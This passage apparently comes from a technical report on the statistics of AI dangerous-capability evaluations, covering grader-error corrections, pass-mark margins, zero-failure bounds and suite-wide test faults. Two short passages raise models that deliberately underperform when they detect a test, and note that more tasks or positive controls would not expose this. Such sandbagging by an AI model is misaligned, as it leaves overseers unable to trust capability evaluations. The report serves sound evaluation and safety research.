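If g is 5%, the corrected rate drops to 35/80, or 43.8%. A high g therefore helps a developer who wants to show inability, so the developer should have to demonstrate it with an audit of passes. Without such an audit, the cautious value of g is zero. Some values of g are also impossible for a given score. Unless chance has distorted the score, a test that passes 45% of a model's true failures cannot produce a score of 40%, and the formula would return a negative pass rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues advise analysts to discard such combinations in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026).

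Their example shows how much uncertainty a correction can add. Of 225 pregnant people in an East African study, 12 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's false positive rate, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

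The variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give shows where the uncertainty comes from. In the notation used here, the squared standard error of p is:

[q(1 − q)/n + p²f(1 − f)/m₁ + (1 − p)²g(1 − g)/m₀] / (1 − f − g)²

Here n is the number of test tasks, m₁ is the number of audited true successes used to estimate f, and m₀ is the number of audited true failures used to estimate g. Suppose an audit of 50 true successes and 50 true failures gives estimates of 15% for f and 5% for g. The standard error of the corrected rate is 7.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the raw score, and the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 58%. The interval is only a rough guide, because *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that intervals based on this normal approximation perform poorly.

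Audits of this size are common and often too small. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes an experiment in which 48 calibration results per condition left the corrected difference between two conditions anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with f at 10% and g at 30%, narrowing the interval to less than ten points requires about 200 audited answers, even with an unlimited number of test questions. They suggest starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then using the rest of the audit on whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

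Dividing by 1 − f − g magnifies chance variation in the score, and the effect grows as f + g approaches 1. When f + g equals 1, a model that can do a task is no more likely to get a recorded pass than one that can't, so the score carries no information about ability. The effect is large well before then. If f is 50% and g is 30%, scores of 35%, 40% and 45% correct to 25%, 50% and 75%. Chance alone would shift the score by about five tasks in either direction, which is enough to put the model far below the threshold or far above it.

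Some real graders come close to this. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested AI models as graders of other models' answers to exam-style questions. When Mistral Large graded biology answers by Gemma 3, a small Google model, 1 − f − g was 0.09, with an interval that included zero. For Qwen 2.5's answers to the same questions, it was 0.38. Lee and colleagues had shown that error rates carry over from one set of answers to another if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct, but these two figures show that this condition can fail. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying a single set of error rates to both models gave a confident ranking in the wrong order.

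Programs that grade agent tasks usually do better. When f is between 10% and 25% and g is small, the division magnifies errors by about a third, so the correction is usable. Instability is a bigger concern for tests that rely on AI graders or on human judges who disagree, as some biology tests do.

### Turning a correction into a pass mark

Instead of correcting each score, a developer can work out in advance what score to expect from a model exactly at the threshold. Putting p = T into the measurement equation gives the pass mark:

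T(1 − f) + (1 − T)g

If f is 15% and g is zero, a threshold of 50% becomes a mark of 42.5%. A developer who instead counts every unsolvable task as a success needs q + d to stay below T, so if 15% of tasks are unsolvable, the mark drops to 35%. The model that scored 40% is below the first mark but above the second, so the result depends on what the developer assumes about the unsolvable tasks.

Engineers who check manufactured parts face the same problem. *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value, and calls the gap between them the guard band. These correspond respectively to the threshold, the pass mark and the safety margin. JCGM (2012), an international guide to such decisions, gives a formula for the probability that an item is within its limit. That probability is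 one half when the best estimate equals the limit. A model that scores 42.5% is therefore about as likely as not to be over the threshold, so the margin needs a further allowance for chance.

Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true pass rate is exactly 50%. The mark must then be 1.645 standard errors below that model's expected score. The last column rounds down to a whole task.

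| Allowance for defects | Expected score at the threshold | Mark with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| None, all 100 tasks sound | 50% | 41% |
| f = 15%, g = 0 | 42.5% | 34% |
| 15 unsolvable tasks, all counted as successes | 35% | 27% |

On a sound test, a score of 40% would just be low enough. With either allowance for defects, it is too high.

The developer adds the two allowances in full because missed successes always lower the score. In the middle row, 7.5 points for defects and 8.1 for chance make a margin of 15.6. Uncertainty about f could move the mark up or down, independently of the sampling error, so the developer squares the two standard errors, adds the squares and takes the square root. If the 15% comes from an audit of 50 true successes, its standard error is 5 points, which moves the mark by 2.5 points. Combining this with a sampling error of 4.9 points gives 5.5 points,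 and the mark drops from 34% to 33%.

That change is small here, but it becomes the main one as the test grows. With 1,000 tasks and the same defect rate, the mark could be almost 40% if sampling error were the only uncertainty. Uncertainty about f keeps it below 38%, and only a bigger audit can reduce that uncertainty.

METR played down the effect of its seven problematic tasks partly because the 46-minute change was small compared with the confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. That reasoning would fail near a threshold, because a known error in one direction should be included in the safety margin however wide the interval is.

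A margin calculated this way covers only measurement error. JCGM treats the limit as fixed and distinguishes doubts about where to set it from measurement uncertainty.

### When the defects are in the hardest tasks

So far the margin has been based on one defect rate for the whole test. But audits by OpenAI and by Dan and colleagues suggest that defects are often concentrated in the tasks that models fail.

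METR's data also suggest that defects distort the top of the scale most. To find the longest time horizon its tasks could measure, METR combined the best result from any agent on each task. This hypothetical agent's time horizon was about 10 hours on the full set and 15 hours 35 minutes without the potentially problematic tasks, an increase of more than half, compared with 28% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The combined figures are biased upwards because they use the luckiest agent on every task and may include runs with cheating.

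Whether this makes a uniform margin too small depends on which score the threshold applies to. Suppose the 100 tasks consist of 60 easier ones, three of them unsolvable, and 40 hard ones, 12 of them unsolvable. Suppose also that a model would pass 70% of the easier tasks and 20% of the hard ones if all were sound. Its true pass rate is 50%, and it loses about 4.5 of its 50 successes to the broken tasks, so f is 9%. The uniform allowance of 15% is therefore larger than necessary for a threshold on the total score, because the model would have failed most of the broken tasks anyway.

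But the hard tasks are often the ones that matter for safety. If the threshold is half of the 40 hard tasks, a uniform allowance of 15% lowers the mark from 20 passes to 17. But 30% of the hard tasks are unsolvable, so a model exactly at the threshold would be expected to pass only 14. A model that could do 23 of the 40 if all were solvable would pass about 16, which is under the mark even though the model is three tasks over the threshold. Counting all 12 unsolvable tasks as successes would lower the mark to eight.

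When g is zero, the allowance for defects is T × f, so it grows with the threshold. A 15% false negative rate lowers a threshold of 50% by 7.5 points and one of 90% by 13.5 points. If 15 of the 100 tasks are unsolvable, no model can score above 85%, so a developer who makes no allowance for defects could never find a model over a 90% threshold.

A task can be labeled "hard" because it is defective. The frontier systems now solve 15 of the 18 tasks that no system had solved before Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions. If the model in the running case did as well on its 15 unsolvable tasks once they were repaired, it would pass 12 or 13 of them and score above the threshold. A weaker model would probably gain less, since those frontier systems solve nearly everything in the benchmark. Still, developers should set a separate margin for each level of difficulty, and they should define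 the levels by how long the tasks take people, as METR does, rather than by how often models fail.

### Defects that survive an audit

Audits rarely find every defect. SWE-bench Verified, for example, still had flaws after its first screening. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI models to look for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment. They found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, that several rounds of review involving nine subject experts had missed. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. One task told the agent to analyse a particular file of heart recordings, but the reference solution used a different file. Another asked for molecules in a standard chemical notation, but its grader checked for drug names.

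Different methods also find different defects. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, one audit compared instructions with tests and flagged 161 tasks. A second audit examined failed runs and flagged 54, only 15 of which the first had caught. The records available to reviewers also affect how many errors they find. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one AI reviewer found eight grader errors instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten.

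To include missed defects in the margin, a developer can divide the number of defects found by the share the audit is likely to catch. On a set of 50 biology tasks, Tu and colleagues' method matched 83.3% of the faults experts had already identified. If the audit in the running case caught the same share, there would be 18 unsolvable tasks in total, including the 15 already known. The upper limit on the model's pass rate would rise from 55% to 58%. Before allowing for sampling error, the mark would fall from 42.5% to 41%, or from 35% to 32% if the developer counts all 18 as successes.

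The 83.3% is probably too high, because the experts' list was incomplete too. If the audit caught only half the unsolvable tasks, there would be 30 of them, and the lower mark would be 20%. A developer can test its auditors by planting known faults, or by having two teams work separately and comparing their findings.

The safety margin should allow for grader errors even when an audit finds none. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* does not treat a grader as perfect just because it made no mistakes in the sample. If the grader passed all 50 true successes in the sample, f, the share of true successes it wrongly fails, could still be almost 6%. Allowing for that would lower a 50% threshold to about 47%.

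### Whether a wide margin rewards bad tests

Someone might object to margins because a developer who can compensate for broken tasks by lowering the pass mark has less reason to repair them. The regulator would then learn little about the model from the test.

Counting unsolvable tasks as successes mostly gives developers an incentive to repair them. With no margin, broken tasks help the developer, because if 15% of tasks are unsolvable, a model with a true pass rate of up to 58.8% can stay under a 50% threshold. With the margin, each unsolvable task in a 100-task test lowers the maximum allowed score by one percentage point. Adding more tasks with the same defect rate can never raise that maximum above 35%. Repairing the 15 tasks raises it from 27% to 41%, with sampling error included. This helps models with true pass rates between about 32% and 41%, which would usually score above the 27%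 maximum but within the 41% one.

Repairing the 15 tasks would take little time by comparison, about 30 hours at the SWE-Bench Pro V2 rate of two hours each. Finding the defects can also be inexpensive. Tu and colleagues audited 50 complex tasks for less than $15. The developer should also check the repairs. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, solve each repaired task from the new instructions alone.

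For the model that passed 40 tasks, repairs would replace the range of 40% to 55% with a single score, but they probably wouldn't clear the model. If it passed seven of the 15 repaired tasks, it would score 47%, which is below the threshold but well above the 41% maximum that allows for sampling error. To stay within that maximum, it could pass at most one of the repaired tasks. To clear a model that scores 47%, the developer would need about 750 sound tasks.

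The objection does hold for defects that nobody has found. Unless the safety margin allows for such defects, a developer benefits from them and has little reason to look hard for them, which is a good argument for independent auditors. Repairs also bring no immediate benefit to a developer whose model scores 20%, since that model is below the threshold with or without them, but a stronger successor may not be.

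## Limits on confidence that a model is below the threshold

Corrections like these work only when the score is above zero. If a model passes no tasks, q is zero, and dividing it by 1 − f still gives zero, however many tasks are defective. But failing every task does not show that the model would never succeed, so the developer needs an upper bound on the true pass rate, p, and some idea of how far to trust that bound.

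### No successes in 60 trials

If the trials are independent and each uses a task drawn at random from the same pool, a model with pass rate p fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 60 failures in 60 trials, the bound is about 5%, because a model with a higher pass rate would fail all 60 less than one time in 20.

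*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the exact formula to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% requires 58.4 trials without an error, which the paper rounds up to 60. Smaller tests give weaker bounds, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, puts at 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. If a model passed none of seven challenges, the number on which Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound on its pass rate would be 35%.

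Whether 5% is low depends on the threshold. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 1% per attempt, the chance is 63%. But if the threshold, T, is a pass rate of 50%, then 60 failures almost completely rule out bad luck as the explanation, and the remaining doubt is about the test itself.

Veterinary epidemiologists have worked on the same problem for four decades. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how a country can support a claim that its cattle are free of a disease. Epidemiologists choose a design prevalence, a low level that the infection would reach or exceed if it were present. They start from the hypothesis that the infection is at or above that level, and reject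 it only after enough negative tests. An inability argument should likewise start from the hypothesis that the model is at or above the threshold, and reject it only if the test evidence is strong enough.

*Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* points out that a run of negative tests can show that prevalence is below the chosen level, but a single positive does not show that it is above. Likewise, one pass in 60 trials instead of none raises the upper bound on p from about 5% to 7.7%, but does not show that p is as high as 5%.

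### Trials that miss successes

Sensitivity, s, is the probability that a test records a success when the model has the ability. A trial records a success with probability ps instead of p, so the bound rises from 3/n to about 3/(ns). After 60 failures, the bound is 6.25% if s is 0.8 and 10% if s is 0.5. To keep it at 5%, the developer would need 75 trials if s is 0.8 and 120 if s is 0.5.

Europe's plan for monitoring lumpy skin disease, a viral infection of cattle, uses this correction. According to *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, if the blood test has a sensitivity of 80%, a country needs clean results from 106 herds to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3.5% of herds are infected. The rule of three gives almost the same number, 107. But the sensitivity was uncertain, with estimates of 83% from experiments, 59% from a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, and 75% to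 80% from later field trials. If 59% were right, 106 clean herds would give only 89% confidence, and the country would need 144 to reach 95%.

The same question comes up in medicine. When a trial finds no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them before applying the rule of three.

The best way to measure an AI test's sensitivity is with a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure draws out the ability. Kaur argues that nobody can weigh a null result without that rate.

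Even a measured rate may be too high, because a very capable reference model might get around a broken tool that would stop a weaker model with the same core skill. The model under test might also deliberately underperform if it detects signs of a test, while the reference model does not. A reference model is most informative as a positive control when its ability is only slightly above the threshold, but developers may find it hard to build one that precisely.

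### Sixty runs of ten tasks

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of one task are often far from independent. Suppose an evaluator runs a capable model six times on each task. If random network failures spoil a fifth of the runs, the chance that all six runs of a given task are spoiled is about one in 16,000. If instead a fifth of the tasks are unsolvable, the sensitivity of a single run is the same 80%, but the model fails every run on those tasks, whether it gets six or 600.

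A model fails an unsolvable task whether or not it has the ability being tested, so repeating the task gives no evidence either way. Treating the 20 attempts at the InterCode task with the unreachable file as independent trials of one model would give an upper bound of 13.9% on its success rate, even though those runs contained no information about that ability.

When tasks are sound but similar, the runs are only partly redundant. Kaur applies a correction from survey statistics called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. With ten tasks, six runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3.5, so the 60 runs count as about 17 and the bound on p is around 17%. If runs of the same task always agree, the effective sample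 size is ten and the bound is 26%.

Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the clustering directly in formal reports. If every run failed, the records contain no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the evaluator has to take a value from other models' results or assume the worst-case value.

The choice of what to count can change a verdict. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test in which an automated evaluator raised no false alarms. Counting the 20 physical components gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, while counting 54 combinations of component and operating regime gives 5.4%. The paper bases its formal conclusion on the 20 components. Similarly, Kaur counts an expert who sends a model 100 probes, each based on the previous answer, as having run one trial.

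### One-sided tests and early stopping

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the inability claim as a formal hypothesis test. It shows when an evaluator can conclude that the true rate is below a given threshold, based on the numbers of independent trials and successes. It gives exact tests for small samples, along with power curves, which show how likely a test is to reach that conclusion when it is true.

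They applied these tools to published results and found that several widely cited reports that models lacked a capability were statistically underpowered for the policy claims made alongside them. For example, ten failures in ten trials leave an upper bound of 26% on the success rate, so no result from ten trials could show that the rate is below 5%. Fifty-nine failures in 59 trials could, but a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 59 only 55% of the time. The other 45% of the time, the model would not be cleared, even though its true rate is well below the threshold.

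Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. *AgentAssay* (2026), which uses the test to check AI agents for regressions, explains that testing stops as soon as there is enough evidence, so the number of trials is not fixed beforehand. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 5%, with a 5% risk of error either way. Each failure multiplies the evidence for the lower rate by 0.99/0.95, and each success divides it by five. The evaluator stops when the evidence favours the lower rate by 19 to 1, which takes 72 failures in a row. One success along the way raises the number of failures needed by 39. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version gives the same guarantees as a fixed test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

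An evaluator has to choose such a rule before starting. *Physical AI* warns that the simple bounds do not account for stopping or continuing at will. For example, either no successes in 60 trials or one success in 93 would support a rate below 5%. A developer who runs 60 trials, sees one success and then decides to run another 33 has used both rules. If the true rate is exactly 5%, using both gives a 7.3% chance of wrongly clearing the model, although each rule alone keeps that chance at 5% or less.

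The chance of a wrong clearance also grows with the number of capabilities tested. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten unrelated capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of missing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40%. The Bonferroni correction, one of those that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, divides the permitted error among the tests. To be cleared on each capability, the model would then have to fail 104 times in a row instead of 59. The correction matters most when the developer decides on safeguards separately for each capability. If the release stops whenever any one test fails to clear the model, a 5% chance of error on each test is low enough without the correction.

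None of these methods extends the conclusion beyond the kind of task tested. Kaur shows that total failure on one distribution of tasks places no limit on success on another unless something links the two. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when tests on part of a family of tasks can support a guarantee about the whole family, and find that the number of tests needed depends on how much the environments differ. These methods also don't answer Barnett and Thiergart's objection about better tools and training.

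### What 520 harmless answers prove

An upper bound shows which pass rates are compatible with the results, but not the probability that the model is dangerous. That probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. The result changes it through the likelihood ratio, which in Kaur's version is the chance of the result if the risk is elevated, divided by its chance if the risk is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the more reassuring the result.

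Kaur's main example is a model that gives no harmful answers to a set of 520 adversarial prompts. This would happen 59% of the time if the true rate of harmful answers were 0.1%, and 77% of the time if it were 0.05%. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, so someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at about 44%.

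The ratio is so weak partly because the two rates are close together. But even if the alternative to 0.1% were a model that never gives a harmful answer, the ratio would be 0.59, and 520 clean results would still lower an even chance to only 37%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same results give a ratio of 0.07 and lower an even chance to 7%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, because they work for fairly common harms, though not for rare ones. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 prompts at a rate of 1%, but 46,049 at 0.01%.

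These figures concern harmful answers, which depend on a model's willingness as well as its ability. The same arithmetic applies to a claim that a model is unable to do something, but large samples are much harder to get because one attempt at a cyber task can take hours.

Improving the test procedure helps more than enlarging the sample. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of an adaptive red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would divide the odds of elevated risk by nine, the same reduction that about 4,400 of the fixed prompts would give at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. Kaur concedes that the success rate against safe models is hard to estimate. The corresponding rate is easier to estimate for an inability argument, because a model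 without the ability should almost never pass a sound task honestly.

### The floor set by a suite-wide fault

A single fault that affects every task can invalidate all these calculations. For example, the agent's software may lack a tool that every task requires, or the grader may read the agent's answers from the wrong file. We write b for the probability of such a fault.

Suppose that before testing, there is a 30% chance that the model is above the threshold. Suppose also that a sound suite would always reveal a model above the threshold, and that a model below it would fail every task. Out of 1,000 models like this, 300 are above the threshold and 700 are below. If b is 5%, a fault hides the ability of 15 of the 300. Those 15 fail every task, and so do the 700 models below the threshold. A model that fails every task therefore has a 15/715, or 2.1%, chance of being above the threshold.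 If b is 20%, a fault hides the ability of 60 of the 300, and the chance rises to 60/760, or 7.9%.

This is Bayes' rule. The probability of total failure is b for a model above the threshold and 1 for a model below it, so:

P(above threshold | total failure) = 0.3b / (0.3b + 0.7)

The number of trials does not appear in the formula, so more trials cannot lower the result. In practice, even a sound suite can miss the ability, so extra trials help up to a point. The table shows the chance that a model is above the threshold after it has failed every trial. The prior is again 30%, and a model above the threshold has a 5% chance of success on each trial of a sound suite.

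| Trials, all failed | b = 0 | b = 5% | b = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.3% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| 60 | 1.9% | 3.9% | 9.2% |
| 120 | 0.09% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| 600 | practically 0 | 2.1% | 7.9% |

With no suite-wide fault, doubling the trials from 60 to 120 cuts the remaining doubt twentyfold. If b is 20%, it barely matters.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) analyses hidden faults of this kind in other fields. In its police line-up example, a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but in a badly run line-up every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are badly run and the prior chance of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few witnesses, further agreement lowers that probability, because witnesses in a properly run line-up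 would have disagreed by then.

The same reversal can happen with a capability test. In the table, a model below the threshold fails every task, which is rarely true of a suite with some easy tasks. Suppose a model below the threshold has a 10% chance of passing each task, a model above it has a 50% chance, and b is 5%. Seven straight failures lower the chance that the model is above the threshold from 30% to 4.7%. After 40 straight failures, that chance is back up to 25%, because a fault then explains the results better than a lack of skill does.

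Easy tasks are therefore useful as controls. If the model passes a few, the tools, network and grader work at least for those tasks, and b should fall. But hard tasks may depend on different equipment. The internet failures in the InterCode exercise occurred mostly in the hard tasks, so passes on the easy ones would not have revealed the problem.

A second test suite also helps if its faults are independent of the first suite's. If each suite has a 5% chance of failing, using both would lower the floor from 2.1% to about 0.1%. A 1% chance of a fault that affects both, for instance in the software that connects the model to its tools, would keep the floor at or above 0.4%.

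Adding tasks does not correct for sandbagging, just as it does not correct for a suite-wide fault. A model that recognises a test and deliberately fails it will fail 600 tasks as readily as 60. A positive control would not expose this, because the reference model is not sandbagging.

The audits of defective tasks counted faults one task at a time, so they provide no estimate of b, but it still isn't safe to treat b as zero. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes the general point that a very small risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. For example, a report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, with a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, raises the total to just over one in a million, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possible flaw, which the report didn't count.

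### Models just past the threshold

The discussion so far treats the model as either above or below the threshold, but a model that has only just crossed it is harder to detect than one far beyond it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) represents this by placing danger on a single scale and ordering the tests along it. The function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level y. Tests for levels beyond the model's true ability always fail, and the model's estimated danger is the highest level at which some test succeeded.

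Evaluators detect a crossing if at least one test between the threshold and the model's true level succeeds. Over a very short step of length Δ in that range, the tests miss with a probability of about 1 − rΔ, where r is the rate of detection per unit of the scale. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the chance that every test misses, exp(−∫r), where the integral runs from the threshold to the model's true level. The chance of detection is therefore 1 − exp(−∫r).

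If r is constant at 1 and the model is one unit past the threshold, the chance of detection is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. Halving r to 0.5 lowers it to 39%. With the same 30% prior and no false alarms, a negative test result would leave a 14% chance that the model is one unit past the threshold if r is 1, and a 21% chance if r is 0.5. Unsolvable tasks lower r directly. If they make up a fifth of the tests at every level, r falls from 1 to 0.8 and the chance of detection falls from 63% to 55%.

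Where the sensitive tests lie on the scale matters as much as how many there are. In one illustration, Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 on a scale of 0 to 10 and let r fall to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had not had time to build harder tests. With strong testing below level 6, the chance of missing the crossing entirely is about 10%. With testing a quarter as sensitive, the chance is 40%, but it would be less than 10% if that weaker testing continued up the whole scale. If the threshold is above level 6, evaluators miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, even with strong testing lower down. Defects concentrated in hard tasks would have a similar effect, because they reduce sensitivity at the levels where tests would need to detect a newly dangerous model.

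The figures are illustrative, and the calculation is simpler than real testing. It assumes that there are no false positives, that capabilities fall on a single scale, and that misses at different levels are independent. If one fault could affect the whole suite, the misses would not be independent, and the chance of detection could not exceed 1 − b, however far past the threshold the AI model is.

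### Seven claims at 99.3%

A model's failed test is only one part of a safety case, and doubts about the other parts add to any doubt about the test. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence in part of the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which developers check that an argument is logically sound, search for objections, then assign probabilities to its lowest-level claims and combine them to get probabilities for the claims they support.

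The part they chose concerns novel attacks, which the template handles by monitoring after release, so their figures don't cover failed test tasks. The claim was that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rests on three smaller claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within the next five, and the model goes offline within one more. With four supporting assumptions, there are seven components in total.

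Barrett and colleagues assigned made-up probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three smaller claims and allowed for further doubts about the assumptions. Multiplying the probabilities gave 20% confidence. A more cautious method, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1, gave a negative number that they rounded up to zero. To reach 95% confidence by either method, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%. They considered that extremely difficult to achieve for any of the claims, and these components were a small part of a much larger argument.

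The calculation is known to make thorough arguments look weaker than careless ones that leave out their assumptions, because each extra claim can only lower the combined probability. It also treats the claims as independent, though a well-funded and competent team would probably do well at all three tasks. When claims tend to be true together, multiplying their probabilities understates confidence in the whole argument, which is a cautious error. Assuming independence is risky for a series of test runs, because if runs tend to fail together, failure in all of them is weaker evidence of inability than it looks.

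### Whether the numbers mislead

Many safety engineers distrust numerical estimates of confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative opinion of quantitative confidence methods and one a positive opinion. Some doubted that a single number could capture qualitative evidence. Barrett and colleagues also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that advocates usually illustrate their methods with examples instead of testing whether they work, and that some of the methods can give implausible results. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, advise using its figures to compare arguments, not as absolute levels of confidence.

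*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) argues instead that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, though it urges caution where a conclusion depends heavily on the details. It also warns that choosing pessimistic values throughout can amount to "crying wolf". Barrett and colleagues fell between the two positions. They found credible numbers very hard to obtain but thought trying to produce them improved the safety case, because it exposed weak points and helped them decide which to investigate first.

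The numbers of trials and successes are recorded, and Kaur points out that a laboratory can report the upper bound with no extra work. A positive control can measure sensitivity, at least roughly. But the prior and b are judgements. If the prior could be anywhere from 10% to 50% and b from 1% to 20%, the floor could be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. A safety case that gave only the 2.1% from the worked example would be badly misleading.

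In the table, with 120 failed trials and b at 5%, running another 480 trials lowers the remaining doubt from 2.2% to 2.1%, while halving b lowers it to 1.1%. Halving b is the better step whatever the prior, so a developer who cannot defend a particular prior still has good reason to spend the money on checking the test.

The critics make a strong case against reporting a single headline figure, but a much weaker one against showing the calculation with a range of inputs. Leaving out the numbers does not remove the judgements behind them. In earlier work, Barnett and Thiergart argued that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and a sentence such as "a fault affecting the whole suite is unlikely" would partly do this. But one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 20%. In the worked example, 5% gives a 2.1% chance that the model is above the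 threshold, and 20% gives a 7.9% chance.

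## Decision rules when missing a dangerous capability costs more than a false alarm

Whether a 2.1% or a 7.9% chance of being above the threshold is low enough depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Clearing a model means treating it as below the threshold. If the developer clears a model that is really above the threshold, the developer has missed a dangerous capability, at a cost C_miss. If the developer declines to clear a model that is really below the threshold, the developer has raised a false alarm, at a cost C_alarm, which includes the delay, the extra safeguards and whatever good the model would have done in the meantime.

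Write x for the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is above the threshold. Clearing it has an expected cost of x × C_miss, and declining has an expected cost of (1 − x) × C_alarm. Clearing is the cheaper choice only if

x < C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer can clear the model only if the chance that it has the capability is below 5%. With a 20% chance of a suite-wide fault, that chance stays at 7.9% or higher however many trials the model fails, so under this rule the developer can't clear the model by running more of the same trials and has to find out whether the test works.

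The same arithmetic gives the highest probability, b, of a suite-wide fault that a developer can tolerate. As before, the table is based on a 30% prior and a test that always reveals the ability when there is no such fault.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Highest acceptable doubt | Highest acceptable b |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 58% |
| 19 | 5% | 12% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.4% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.23% |

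Someone who thinks a miss is about a thousand times worse than a false alarm would have to be 99.8% sure that no single fault had spoiled the whole test. That level of confidence seems hard to reach without strong positive controls.

A test result can meet the 95% confidence standard while the chance that the model has the dangerous capability is still above the 5% limit. Suppose the threshold is a pass rate of 5%, the suite is sound and a model fails all 60 trials. The 95% confidence bound on its pass rate is then below the threshold. But if people had good reason before the test to put the chance that the model was above the threshold at 80%, perhaps because its predecessor came close, the chance afterwards is still about 16%.

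The developer can also investigate before deciding. If the doubt is 7.9% and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, clearing the model has an expected loss of 1.5 false alarms, and declining to clear it has an expected loss of 0.92. An audit and retest that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 0.92 of a false alarm. If a false alarm means holding back a major model for weeks, that is a large budget compared with the 404 engineer-hours spent on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

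### METR's guidelines as a worked rule

METR's 2024 guidelines for drawing out a model's abilities settle doubtful cases as if missing a capability were much worse than a false alarm, though they don't specify a ratio between the two. The score is meant to reflect what people could get from the model with a plausible amount of further work. For example, a thief might fine-tune a stolen model, and users of a popular model will try many approaches the evaluators never thought of.

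The guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure, such as the agent's software cutting off the end of the instructions, has little to do with underlying ability, and a small fix for it would work on nearly any set of tasks. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR calls the failures in between tradeoffs, because a fix would help on one task but might do harm on others, as when an agent checks every step and runs out of its token allowance.

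Evaluators first work on a practice set and try to reduce failures of every kind. On the final test, real failures still count as failures. A failure caused by a bug in the task always counts as spurious, so evaluators have to repair the task or record a success. In the running example of 40 passes and 15 unsolvable tasks, an evaluator with no time for repairs would record 55%, and the developer could not clear the model at a threshold of 50%.

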